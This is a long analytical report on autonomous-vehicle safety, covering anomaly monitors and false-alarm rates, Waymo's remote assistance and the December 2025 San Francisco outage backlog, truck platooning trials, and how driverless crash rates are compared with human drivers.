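On real hazards, the best of seven older methods missed 43 per cent, so 16 per cent is a large improvement. But no single monitor was best in every condition, and results on artificial images were a poor guide to results on real ones. Grounding DINO missed almost none of the images with artificial rain, which mimics drops on the lens, but missed about a third of those taken in real rain.

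Even the good results for real fog and snow may overstate how well the monitors detect those conditions. Those images came from a different data set, so the monitors may have partly detected different streets or a different camera. The light-fog test avoids this problem by adding fog to Cityscapes images, and Grounding DINO missed over a third of the foggy images in that test.

An unfamiliar image does not always cause an error. Keser and colleagues ran a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes on images of Indian roads, then kept only the quarter that their monitor rated most familiar. The network's average overlap with the correct labels rose from 43.6 to 49.4 per cent. The monitor's ratings were therefore related to the network's errors, but discarding three-quarters of the images raised the average by only about 6 percentage points.

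Redoubt monitors the planner instead of the camera image. One part uses the planner's internal features and its confidence in its candidate paths to estimate how unusual the scene is. Another predicts whether the chosen path will lead to a collision or leave the drivable area. Wang and colleagues sorted nuPlan's 73 scenario types by frequency and treated the more common half, which made up 95 per cent of the data, as familiar. They tested four planners in open-loop and closed-loop conditions.

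At a 5 per cent false alarm rate, Redoubt missed an average of 55 to 61 per cent of the unfamiliar scenes, depending on the type of test. The best earlier methods missed about 74 per cent. The path check also did not separate good plans from bad ones well. When set to catch 95 per cent of the cases that ended in an at-fault collision in reactive traffic, it also flagged 58 per cent of those that did not.

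Wang and colleagues report that the two checks together caught 90.5 per cent of potentially unsafe situations, but they do not give the false alarm rate for this result. That rate matters because an alarm that went off in every scene would catch 100 per cent. They also count every unfamiliar scene as potentially unsafe, even if the planner drives through it without a violation.

### Why most alarms are false

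False alarms are a serious problem because unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose 1 scene in 10,000 is novel, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of novel scenes but also raises an alarm in 5 per cent of ordinary ones. In a million scenes:

- 100 scenes are novel, and the monitor catches 95 of them.
- 999,900 scenes are ordinary, and the monitor raises 49,995 false alarms.

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms, about 0.2 per cent, are correct. If the monitor judges one scene per second, it raises a false alarm about every 20 seconds, while a novel scene appears about once every three hours. With the same false alarm rate and a detection rate of 40 per cent, close to Redoubt's, fewer than 0.1 per cent of alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct at the original detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

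Requiring three alarms in a row should reduce false alarms. If errors in successive images were independent, the false alarm rate would fall to 0.0125 per cent (0.05³), the monitor would still detect 86 per cent of novel scenes (0.95³), and about 41 per cent of its alarms would be correct. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a shadow that triggers a false alarm in one image will probably trigger another in the next. Waiting for three alarms also uses time that the car may need for braking.

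When a car enters a new city or meets the first snow of the winter, nearly every scene may be unfamiliar, and the monitor may raise an alarm almost constantly. Conformal calibration, a statistical way to set the alarm threshold for a chosen error rate, no longer guarantees that rate in a new region because driving there doesn't resemble the calibration data.

### Slowing down, stopping and asking for help

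The best response depends partly on the consequences of a false alarm. A car can slow slightly on weak evidence because this delays it by only a few seconds, but it needs stronger evidence to stop in traffic, which can cause a crash. In a platoon, the response must also allow for the vehicles a few metres behind. An alarm is useless if the planner does not act on it, as when a car detects a flooded road but still drives into it.

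A car needs an early warning to respond gently. Slowing at 2 m/s², it takes 7.5 seconds and 56 m to stop from 15 m/s, and 15 seconds and 225 m from 30 m/s. At 30 m/s, a six-second warning gives the car 180 m to slow down, so it would still reach the hazard at about 13 m/s.

If the car cannot continue, it should reach a minimal risk condition. Ideally it parks out of traffic, but this requires a free space and enough working sensors to get there. Stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on is much simpler. This can protect the passengers from hazards ahead, but the stopped car obstructs other road users, including emergency vehicles.

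A stopped or slow car can also request remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's agents respond only to these requests and do not monitor the cars continuously. The driving system decides whether to follow their advice. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, and the agent also needs time to understand the scene. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a special team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle.

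The car can reject an agent's advice, which is supposed to protect it from the agent's mistakes. Senator Markey's office questioned seven American operators in 2026 and reported that every company claimed its system would ignore dangerous advice. The office added that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on these claims.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about one for every 43 cars. If every car were on the road and asked for help at each false alarm in the example above, the agents would receive 150 requests a second. A company therefore has to limit requests to far fewer situations, and it usually sets staffing levels on the assumption that the cars will not all need help at once.

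### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*). According to Fortune (2025), some stopped before dark intersections with their hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle, where drivers had to swerve round them.

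Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. According to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*, the city's emergency chief later testified that police had to help move cars at four or more intersections and that one member of her staff spent nearly an hour on hold with the company.

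Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. On the day of a power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they made so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested.

Calculating a success rate from the figure of 7,000 also requires the number of failures. In January a Waymo lawyer declined to say how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company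 investigation, gives almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, and about 60 cars that people had to remove by hand. Ordinary congestion may have caused some of the 1,600 stops, so that count does not necessarily conflict with the 63 cases CBS News gives.

### How a shared cause overwhelms the agents

An example with invented request rates shows how such a backlog can form. Suppose 800 cars share 20 agents, close to the ratio Waymo reported, and each request takes an agent one minute. The agents can then answer 1,200 requests an hour.

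On a normal day, each of the fleet's 800 cars asks for help about once every two hours, for unrelated reasons, which makes 400 requests an hour, or 6.7 a minute on average. If the requests are independent, more than 20 will arrive in the same minute only about once in 140,000 minutes, or roughly every three months, so twenty agents seem more than enough.

Now the power fails. Each moving car reaches a dark signal every five minutes and asks for confirmation at one in four, which is three requests an hour. The whole fleet would make 2,400 requests an hour, twice what the agents can answer. Cars stop while they wait, which reduces the number of new requests, so the queue grows until

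3 × (number of cars still moving) = 1,200

This leaves 400 cars moving and 400 stopped, with an average of 20 minutes from request to answer. If the requests are harder than usual and take two minutes each, only 200 cars keep moving. Stopped cars may also block others, which then need help too. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis blocked each other during the outage, so an agent might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

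In the original example, doubling the number of agents to 40 would let them keep up with the requests. Twenty agents would be enough if the cars sent requests at fewer than one dark signal in eight.

Waymo's main fix takes the second approach. The company said it would give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The change should shorten the queue, but it removes some of the human checks, and Waymo did not say in its announcement how often agents had stopped a car from making a mistake. Waymo also promised to improve its emergency procedures and training for first responders.

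Adding agents or reducing requests would not help a car that has lost its connection. CBS News reports that when the mobile network failed, the cars lost contact with the company and most of them pulled over and parked. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, argued that cars could pull over without a connection but that regulations required one. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for mandatory backup remote operations.

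The outage update also addressed only one cause that can affect many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco, and some ran out of charge and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Later that month, the mayor asked California for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

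An operator can avoid the queue by taking cars off the road before conditions deteriorate. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service only after several cars had got stuck on flooded streets, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the company stopped the service five days later, ahead of the next storms. Stopping early works for a forecast storm, but an earthquake gives almost no warning and could cut the power, the mobile network and the roads at once. After the December outage, Koopman said regulators should require proof that driverless fleets can handle an earthquake.

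## Platooning trials on tracks and roads

A truck following 18 m behind another at 65 mph travels that distance in about six-tenths of a second. Its fallback has to work before anyone can help, whereas a taxi can stand still for twenty minutes while it waits for a remote agent. Engineers have tested such short following distances with real vehicles since the 1990s, at first on a road with almost nothing unexpected on it.

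In August 1997, the California PATH research programme at Berkeley drove eight Buick LeSabres about 6.5 m apart at roughly 60 mph on Interstate 15 near San Diego. The cars exchanged their speeds and accelerations by radio and followed magnets in the road surface, so they did not need to recognise lane markings. Barriers separated the 7.6 miles of carpool lanes they used from the rest of the freeway, so they did not encounter cut-ins, slow merging traffic or vehicles without radios.

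### Trucks among ordinary traffic

PATH later put trucks into normal traffic, with funding from California's transport department (Caltrans) and the US Federal Highway Administration. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) For Partially Automated Truck Platooning* (Shladover, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes tests of three Volvo trucks with time gaps from 0.6 to 1.8 seconds. The system controlled only the speed, and a driver steered each truck.

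On a closed track in Quebec, the trucks drove 64 miles at 65 mph with a gap of 0.6 seconds, or 18 m. The second truck strayed at most 0.84 m from its intended distance, and the third at most 1.19 m. The third truck's typical error was 0.23 m, a fifth larger than the second's 0.19 m, although Shladover and colleagues conclude that disturbances did not grow along the line. If errors kept growing at that rate, a tenth truck's typical error would be about 0.8 m, but three trucks are too few to show whether the growth would continue.

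The researchers also staged cut-ins on Interstate 66 in Virginia, at 55 mph. When a car moved in ahead of the third truck, the gap fell from about 35 m to between 15 and 18 m. The truck slowed by about 3 mph and took roughly 30 seconds to recover after the car left. A cut-in ahead of the second truck slowed both followers by about 5 mph. On freeways around San Francisco, other motorists often cut in with little or no warning. Shladover and colleagues say that the prototope could "normally" respond automatically, but this does not establish how often a driver had to brake.

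In a trial on busier roads, the Dutch research organisation TNO drove two loaded trucks between Venlo and the port of Rotterdam over 20 days in the summer of 2022. The cooperative time gaps were 1 and 1.5 seconds, or 22 and 33 m at 80 km/h. If a car cut in, the following truck automatically switched from CACC to ACC and lengthened its target gap by half a second.

*Final evaluation report on vehicle data* (Hogema, van Weperen and colleagues, 2023) reports that on the trips planned for CACC, the pair drove in that mode 72 per cent of the time. But most spells were short, with a median of 31 seconds, compared with 4.6 minutes for ACC. Some may have been failed attempts to switch the system on, but even excluding spells of less than a minute, the median for CACC was only 3.4 minutes.

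Cut-ins ended 16 per cent of the cooperative spells. Another 15 per cent ended because the following driver missed an attention check, in which a tone sounded every two to four minutes and the driver had to tap the accelerator within five seconds. Hogema and colleagues could not identify why 59 per cent of the spells ended.

The following truck used CACC 61 per cent of the time near Rotterdam, where the route has many tunnels and weaving lanes, and 89 per cent of the time on the easiest stretch. Part of the difference is due to the trial's rules, which required drivers to switch CACC off before every tunnel. They also drove only in daylight and did not use the system in heavy rain, snow, dense fog or strong wind, or near roadworks. Hogema and colleagues report no near incidents, but all four drivers had special training, and an operator in the following truck monitored the system.

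### A Canadian winter

Researchers in Alberta tried platooning in colder and hillier conditions. The Alberta Motor Transport Association's *Cooperative Truck Platooning Systems Trial* (2022) describes 41 trips on Highway 2 between Calgary and Edmonton in January 2022, at temperatures from −27 to 12 °C. Two trucks carried commercial freight in ordinary traffic. They platooned on 28 of the trips, for a total of 3,150 km and about 35 hours. The system controlled steering and speed while a driver in each truck supervised.

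The gaps were long, between 89 and 142 m at the usual speed of 95 km/h. The drivers chose a gap of 3, 4 or 5 seconds, and the system added 10 m.

The trial's rules barred platooning in snowfall, fog, freezing rain and strong wind, and on icy or snow-covered roads. Twenty of the 28 platooning trips took place on bare, dry roads and six on bare, wet ones. One trip was on a partly snow-covered road, and another was on a road with ice or snow on the shoulder. The trial therefore tested platooning in the cold much more than in snow.

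In *Cooperative Truck Platooning on Canadian Public Roads during a Winter Season*, Jiang and Shahbakhti calculate that the trucks platooned for an average of 60.7 per cent of the time on the stretch intended for platooning. The share was 59.9 per cent on dry roads, 62.5 per cent on wet roads and 59.0 per cent on the partly snow-covered road. These figures are weak evidence that snow made no difference, because the snow figure comes from a single trip and the share on dry roads varied from 4 to 89 per cent. On two of the dry trips, the driver disliked wearing a headband that measured brain activity, which may have reduced the use of the system.

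The platoon also disengaged an average of 60 times per trip with the 3-second setting and 81 times with the 5-second setting. An average trip included about 74 minutes of platooning, so it disengaged roughly once a minute.

The Alberta Motor Transport Association suggests that the longer gap led to more disengagements because it attracted more cut-ins. The cut-in rate did rise from 1.6 an hour at 3 seconds to 5 an hour at 5 seconds. But at those rates, a typical trip would have had about two cut-ins with the shorter gap and six with the longer one, which is less than a tenth of the disengagements. Most of them must have had other causes. The system's rules give the possibilities:

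| What ended the platoon | Did the following truck's own driver assistance stay on? |
|---|---|
| A vehicle cut in | Yes |
| The radio signal failed | Yes |
| The lead truck went out of view on a bend | Yes |
| The lead driver took over the steering or switched off the assistance | Yes |
| The following driver took over the steering | No |
| Faded lane markings or shadows confused the system | No |
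| Snow blew across the road, or slush covered it | No |
| Something blocked the camera or radar | No |

When the system could not handle the road or the weather, it stopped controlling both steering and speed, and the driver had to take over at once. In several stretches that the association examined closely, the control software rather than the driver repeatedly switched the platoon off and on.

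The trucks communicated over a mobile network, and the median delay ranged from 0.35 to 0.71 seconds depending on the trip. A gap of 3 seconds leaves enough time for such a delay, but with PATH's gap of 0.6 seconds, the follower could travel the full length of the gap before a braking message arrived.

Hills made the spacing less accurate. Jiang and Shahbakhti report an average error in the time gap of 0.55 seconds on flat sections, 0.79 seconds downhill and 0.81 seconds uphill. The 10 m that the system always added probably accounts for about 0.4 seconds of each figure. That would leave less than 0.2 seconds on flat roads but more than 0.4 seconds, or about 11 m, on hills. An 11 m error hardly matters in a 100 m gap, but it is more than half of an 18 m gap.

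The trial also involved no emergency stops. The following truck's hardest braking was 2.02 m/s², after a vehicle suddenly cut in, and the lead truck's braking never reached 2 m/s². The trucks had encountered braking and cut-ins in 225 earlier track tests, according to the Alberta Motor Transport Association's *Cooperative Truck Platooning System (CTPS)*.

### Disturbances that grow along the line

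While platooning in Alberta, the following truck slowed at 0.5 m/s² or more 147 times, and the lead truck 71 times. Cut-ins between the trucks explain some of the difference, since they affect only the follower. But the follower would also brake more often if small disturbances grew from one truck to the next, which would mean the platoon lacked string stability.

In *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?* (2021), Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested the adaptive cruise control (ACC) of seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. They fitted a mathematical model to each car's responses and concluded that all seven were string unstable, meaning that a change in speed can grow as it passes down a line of cars. To check this result for one car model, they drove a line of identical cars. A 6 mph speed change at the front grew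 to 25 mph, at which point the last car's ACC disengaged. Tests by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre also found string instability in commercial ACC cars.

Radio messages between cars can help keep speed changes from growing along a platoon. In 2014, Vicente Milanés and Steven Shladover reported tests with four Infiniti cars in which the factory adaptive cruise control (ACC) amplified speed changes and an added cooperative version (CACC), which used radio messages, damped them. The cars were identical, however, and a platoon on a public road may have to combine vehicles whose controllers respond differently.

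A Japanese government programme tested a platoon of four trucks, each from a different manufacturer, in 2019. The trucks followed an ordinary vehicle as it changed speed gently between 50 and 80 km/h, with a target time gap of 1.6 seconds. The manufacturers' control rules are not public, so Tomisawa, Sugimachi and colleagues, in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control System Identification in Multi-brand Truck Platooning*, estimated them from the recordings.

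One manufacturer's truck added an estimated 0.37 m/s² of acceleration for every 1 m/s by which the vehicle ahead was faster, while another's added only about 0.03 m/s². Tomisawa and colleagues then simulated the trucks in different orders, with harder braking and shorter gaps, and found that the trucks kept their spacing less steadily in some orders than in others. A truck can therefore face an unfamiliar situation on a familiar road if a truck of another make pulls in ahead of it. The road test involved braking of only about 1 m/s², so it does not show how the four makes would perform together in an emergency.

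In *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025), Dutta, Abolfazli and Charalambous tested a controller on four small wheeled robots with a top speed of 1 m/s. Each follower except the first used messages from two robots ahead of it. Their formula gave a minimum time gap of 0.72 seconds for string stability, and they chose 0.78. The robots followed one another stably, but their spacing errors differed from those in simulation. Dutta and colleagues suggest wheel slip, sensor errors and radio delays as possible reasons.

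Delays and lost messages increased once there were more than three robots, but the researchers did not test how this affected the spacing. The design assumed a delay of 0.05 seconds. By their formula, a delay of about 0.13 seconds would raise the minimum gap above the chosen 0.78 seconds. The robots respond more slowly than most cars, so these limits do not apply directly to road vehicles.

In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium tested speed controllers in 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville. It had trained some of the controllers by reinforcement learning, in simulations built from recordings of the same freeway. It also spread the cars through ordinary traffic to smooth its flow, so the test provides little evidence of how a learned controller would perform in a close platoon on an unfamiliar road.

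### The economic case and the choice of gap

Platooning is supposed to save fuel because each truck shelters the one behind it from the wind. Shladover and colleagues measured the savings on the track at 65 mph:

| Time gap | Distance | First truck | Second truck | Third truck | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 18 m | No significant saving | 7% | 11% | About 6% |
| 1.5 s | 44 m | No significant saving | 6% | 9% | About 5% |

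Shortening the gap by 26 m saved only about one more percentage point of fuel. An operator that still has a driver in every truck gains little in return for losing most of the room to brake.

Daimler Trucks stopped developing platooning in January 2019, after several years of tests. It said the fuel savings were smaller than expected even in perfect conditions, and shrank further whenever a platoon broke up and the trucks had to accelerate to reconnect. It saw no business case for platooning with new, aerodynamic trucks on long American routes.

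The Alberta results support Daimler's argument. When the trips ended, before researchers had analysed the data, the association's president, Chris Nash, called platooning safe, efficient and greener, according to Trucknews' *Truck platooning trials conclude in Alberta*. Jiang and Shahbakhti later found that the following truck used an average of 10.7 per cent more fuel than the lead truck on hilly sections and 20.6 per cent more around cut-ins and cut-outs. A journal article on the trial, *Performance Analysis of Cooperative Truck Platooning under Commercial Operation*, gives the figure for cut-ins and cut-outs as 25.8 per cent.

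On flat sections, the following truck used 5.8 per cent less fuel than the lead truck, which Jiang and Shahbakhti count as a saving. But they also report that the lead truck used 8.3 per cent more fuel than the follower when the two drove separately, so the follower used about 7.7 per cent less even without platooning. Unless they corrected for this difference, which they do not mention, platooning may have saved no fuel even on flat roads. At gaps of around 100 m, the follower would get little shelter from the wind anyway.

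Supporters have several replies. Shladover and colleagues argue that a CACC system needs only minor additions to the ACC hardware that trucks already have, so even a modest saving could repay the cost. In their simulation of a busy freeway near Los Angeles, trucks with CACC relieved bottlenecks, which saved time for cars as well. Jiang and Shahbakhti suggest that better gap settings would reduce cut-ins and a controller designed for hills could lower fuel use.

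ENSEMBLE, a four-year European project, reached a less encouraging conclusion about platoons with a driver in every truck. Its members, including all the leading European truck manufacturers, agreed on a common radio protocol. CLEPA's *The ENSEMBLE project ends after 4 years of technology development* describes two versions of platooning. The support function assists drivers and relies on tested technology, while the autonomous function makes each following truck responsible for its own safety. ENSEMBLE's *Final Version Functional specification for white-label truck* (2022) discusses what the project learned from testing the support function with trucks of seven brands.

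According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, only the autonomous function gives fleet owners a direct business case, mainly because it could reduce the cost of drivers. The support function would mostly benefit society through safer roads and greater capacity.

For the autonomous function, which has driverless followers, an ENSEMBLE presentation gives time gaps between 0.3 and 1.2 seconds, or about 7 to 27 m at 80 km/h. The gap depends on an estimate of how well each truck can brake, which takes account of brake temperature and wear, the tyres and the load. The braking formula used earlier shows why the range is so wide. If the leader brakes from 80 km/h at 6 m/s² and the follower starts braking 0.1 seconds later, a gap of 0.3 seconds is enough only if the follower can brake at 5.4 m/s² or more, while 1.2 seconds is enough for a follower that manages only 3.8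 m/s². The shortest gap is therefore safe only if the estimate is right, including on an unfamiliar surface.

### Platoons in service and the people in them

Every truck in these trials had a driver. TNO and the Alberta researchers each used a single route, which their drivers covered repeatedly. Together, their trials included about 56 hours of cooperative driving. Even if no driver had to prevent a crash in that time, the rule of three would show only that such interventions were probably needed less than once every 19 hours. PATH drove on a wider range of freeways, but generally in light to moderate traffic.

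The trials do not show how dependable the drivers were as a fallback either. The Alberta researchers wanted to find out whether the driver of a following truck becomes tired or inattentive, but they got only nine drivers and three weeks of data, not the 20 drivers and six months they had hoped for. According to Trucknews' *Alberta platooning researchers met the realities of Murphy’s Law*, they never got an answer. The missed attention checks in the Netherlands are concerning, although a driver can miss a tone and still be watching the road.

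Current North American projects still use drivers. In 2025, the logistics company EASE began hauling freight on Interstate 70 between Ohio and Indiana in pairs of trucks, each with a driver, that use platooning technology from Kratos. The Government of Ontario's *Cooperative Truck Platooning Pilot Program* covers groups of two or three vehicles with driver support systems.

Chinese developers, including Pony.ai and KargoBot, are pursuing platoons in which a crewed truck leads followers with nobody on board. This could bring the savings in driver costs that ENSEMBLE considered decisive, but it removes the fallback that the Alberta system relied on. If a follower loses the lane markings, it has to continue or stop safely by itself.

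The lead driver can still help in some unfamiliar situations, for example by deciding whether the whole platoon should enter a flooded underpass or obey a police officer's hand signal. But that driver cannot brake in time for a car that cuts in ahead of the third truck.

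## Crash statistics from driverless fleets

The platooning trials were too short to measure crash rates, but driverless taxis have driven far enough to do so. Waymo reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death.

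These percentages depend on which crashes the researchers count and which human drivers they choose for comparison. They are also averages over the streets and weather in which Waymo chose to operate, so they are weaker evidence of how its cars perform in unfamiliar conditions.

### Which crashes count

Since 2021, NHTSA has required operators of automated vehicles to report their crashes. Until June 2025, the rule covered almost any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside entering a parking lot. Human drivers report far less. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of about 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property, or of 32 per cent of those that injure someone. Comparing raw counts would therefore make almost any driverless fleet look dangerous.

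Waymo focuses on crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. It multiplies the injury crash rate for human drivers by about 1.47 (1/0.68) to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to police. It does not adjust the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

Researchers comparing driverless fleets with human drivers must also count crashes the same way for both. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A driverless fleet's record is counted the second way. For American drivers in 2022, the first method gives a rate of 1.9 per million miles and the second gives 3.3.

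The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, corrected for human drivers' under-reporting by adjusting the count of automated-vehicle crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports on 736 of these crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22 per cent. The judgement is subjective, but it avoids assumptions about how many crashes human drivers do not report.

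Nobody was on board in about half of the police-reportable crashes of driverless Waymos, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that this accounts for about 42 per cent of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by a similar 82 per cent.

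Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records on human drivers leave them out too. It can therefore miss crashes that result from a cautious fallback, such as stopping in the road. In October 2025, a Waymo stopped in a lane of US 101, and an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. If neither vehicle touched the Waymo, the comparison would omit the crash even if it had happened on a surface street.

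### Matching the human benchmark

Waymo takes its crash rates for human drivers from police records for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense districts than in suburbs.

The following table gives injury crashes per million miles up to June 2026. The 95 per cent intervals use Waymo's statistical method and are based on crash counts that range from 7 in Atlanta to 58 in Los Angeles.

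| Area | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Waymo (95% interval) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 1.95 | 0.56 (0.42–0.74) | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 6.71 | 0.67 (0.50–0.87) | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 2.49 | 0.86 (0.66–1.12) | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.25 | 0.52 (0.26–0.93) | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 6.44 | 0.81 (0.33–1.67) | −87% |

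Waymo's injury rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark, so the benchmark largely determines where the company appears to do best. The choice of benchmark matters a great deal in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues calculated human injury rates for whole urban areas. After the same correction for under-reporting, their figures for Phoenix and Los Angeles almost match the benchmarks Waymo uses, but their figure for San Francisco is only 1.87. Waymo's injury rate there is 64 per cent below that figure, compared with 90 per cent below the benchmark Waymo uses.

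The likely reason is that Waymo's cars drive mostly in the dense parts of the Bay Area. If so, its adjustment is fair. But the adjustment can reverse a ranking of cities. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) reports on a study that found the widest gap between robotaxis and human drivers in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues also found a wider gap there (76 per cent) than in San Francisco (35 per cent), the opposite of the order in the table.

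Waymo's serious-injury figures are based on very few crashes. It had three, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers, which is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 85 to 99 per cent. In Atlanta it had none, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have had a 15 per cent chance of no such crashes. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistical comparison.

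### Results by type of crash

Teoh and colleagues found 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to 2024, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers, with an interval from 60 to 75 per cent. The next table shows their results alongside Waymo's newer injury figures. A ratio of 1 means Waymo's cars crashed as often as human drivers. The two analyses define some crash types slightly differently.

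| Type of crash | Injury crashes expected from humans | Waymo's injury crashes | Ratio | IIHS ratio, police-reportable crashes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At intersections | 404 | 15 | 0.04 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Sideswipes | 68 | 12 | 0.18 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 0.52 | 0.30 (0.19–0.47) |
| One vehicle only | 72 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 0.07 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
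| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 0.14 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 0.18 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) |

The IIHS figure for cyclists comes from only three crashes, so it does not contradict Waymo's. The improvement is smallest for front-to-rear injury crashes, where the other driver is usually the one who fails to stop. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of hitting another vehicle from behind was 91 per cent below the human rate, but its rate of being hit from behind was only 40 per cent lower. Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's reports on 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of those crashes, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Almost all the mistakes Waymo's cars made came from being too cautious.

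Waymo's staff developed the company's method. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applied it to 56.7 million miles and appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* after peer review. The newer figures use the same methods, and Waymo publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the calculation.

*Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, compares liability claims for driverless cars over 25.3 million miles with those for human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re led the study, and Waymo staff were co-authors. The driverless cars had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Against drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

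The IIHS study is independent of Waymo but had not completed peer review when the institute released it in July 2026. It also relies on Waymo's mileage data and on crash descriptions written by the operators, which can be misleading. When Jang had a language model classify crashes from the descriptions alone, it identified the automated vehicle as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 cases where the recorded points of contact showed that it was. The results for insurance claims, injuries and police-reportable crashes are all in the same direction, so one such weakness is unlikely to explain the whole result.

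### Counts without mileage

Raw crash counts mainly reflect fleet growth. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). But the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the company's crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026.

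The narrower reporting rule of June 2025 must explain part of that fall, but much of it seems to have come earlier. If the series covers California, as the newspaper's yearly counts do, the 2024 rate was 16 crashes per million miles, based on 304 crashes over about 18.5 million driverless miles. The early figures may also include crashes with a supervisor on board, while Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage. If so, the starting rate is too high and the improvement is exaggerated.

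Even this calculation is usually impossible for other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, which stopped driverless service in 2023, and 10 for Amazon's Zoox. Neither company published the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Zoox had 18 reported crashes in California in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Driverless truck fleets lack comparable mileage too, and these studies exclude the freeways that long-distance trucks mainly use. The federal reporting rule does not apply to Baidu's taxis in China.

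Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had nine reported crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or one every 55,000 miles, with a safety monitor in each car. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs) compares this with one police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles for human drivers. The human figure counts each crash once, however many vehicles were involved. Counting each vehicle separately gives one about every 300,000 miles. Tesla's nine crashes also include events that a human driver might never have reported.

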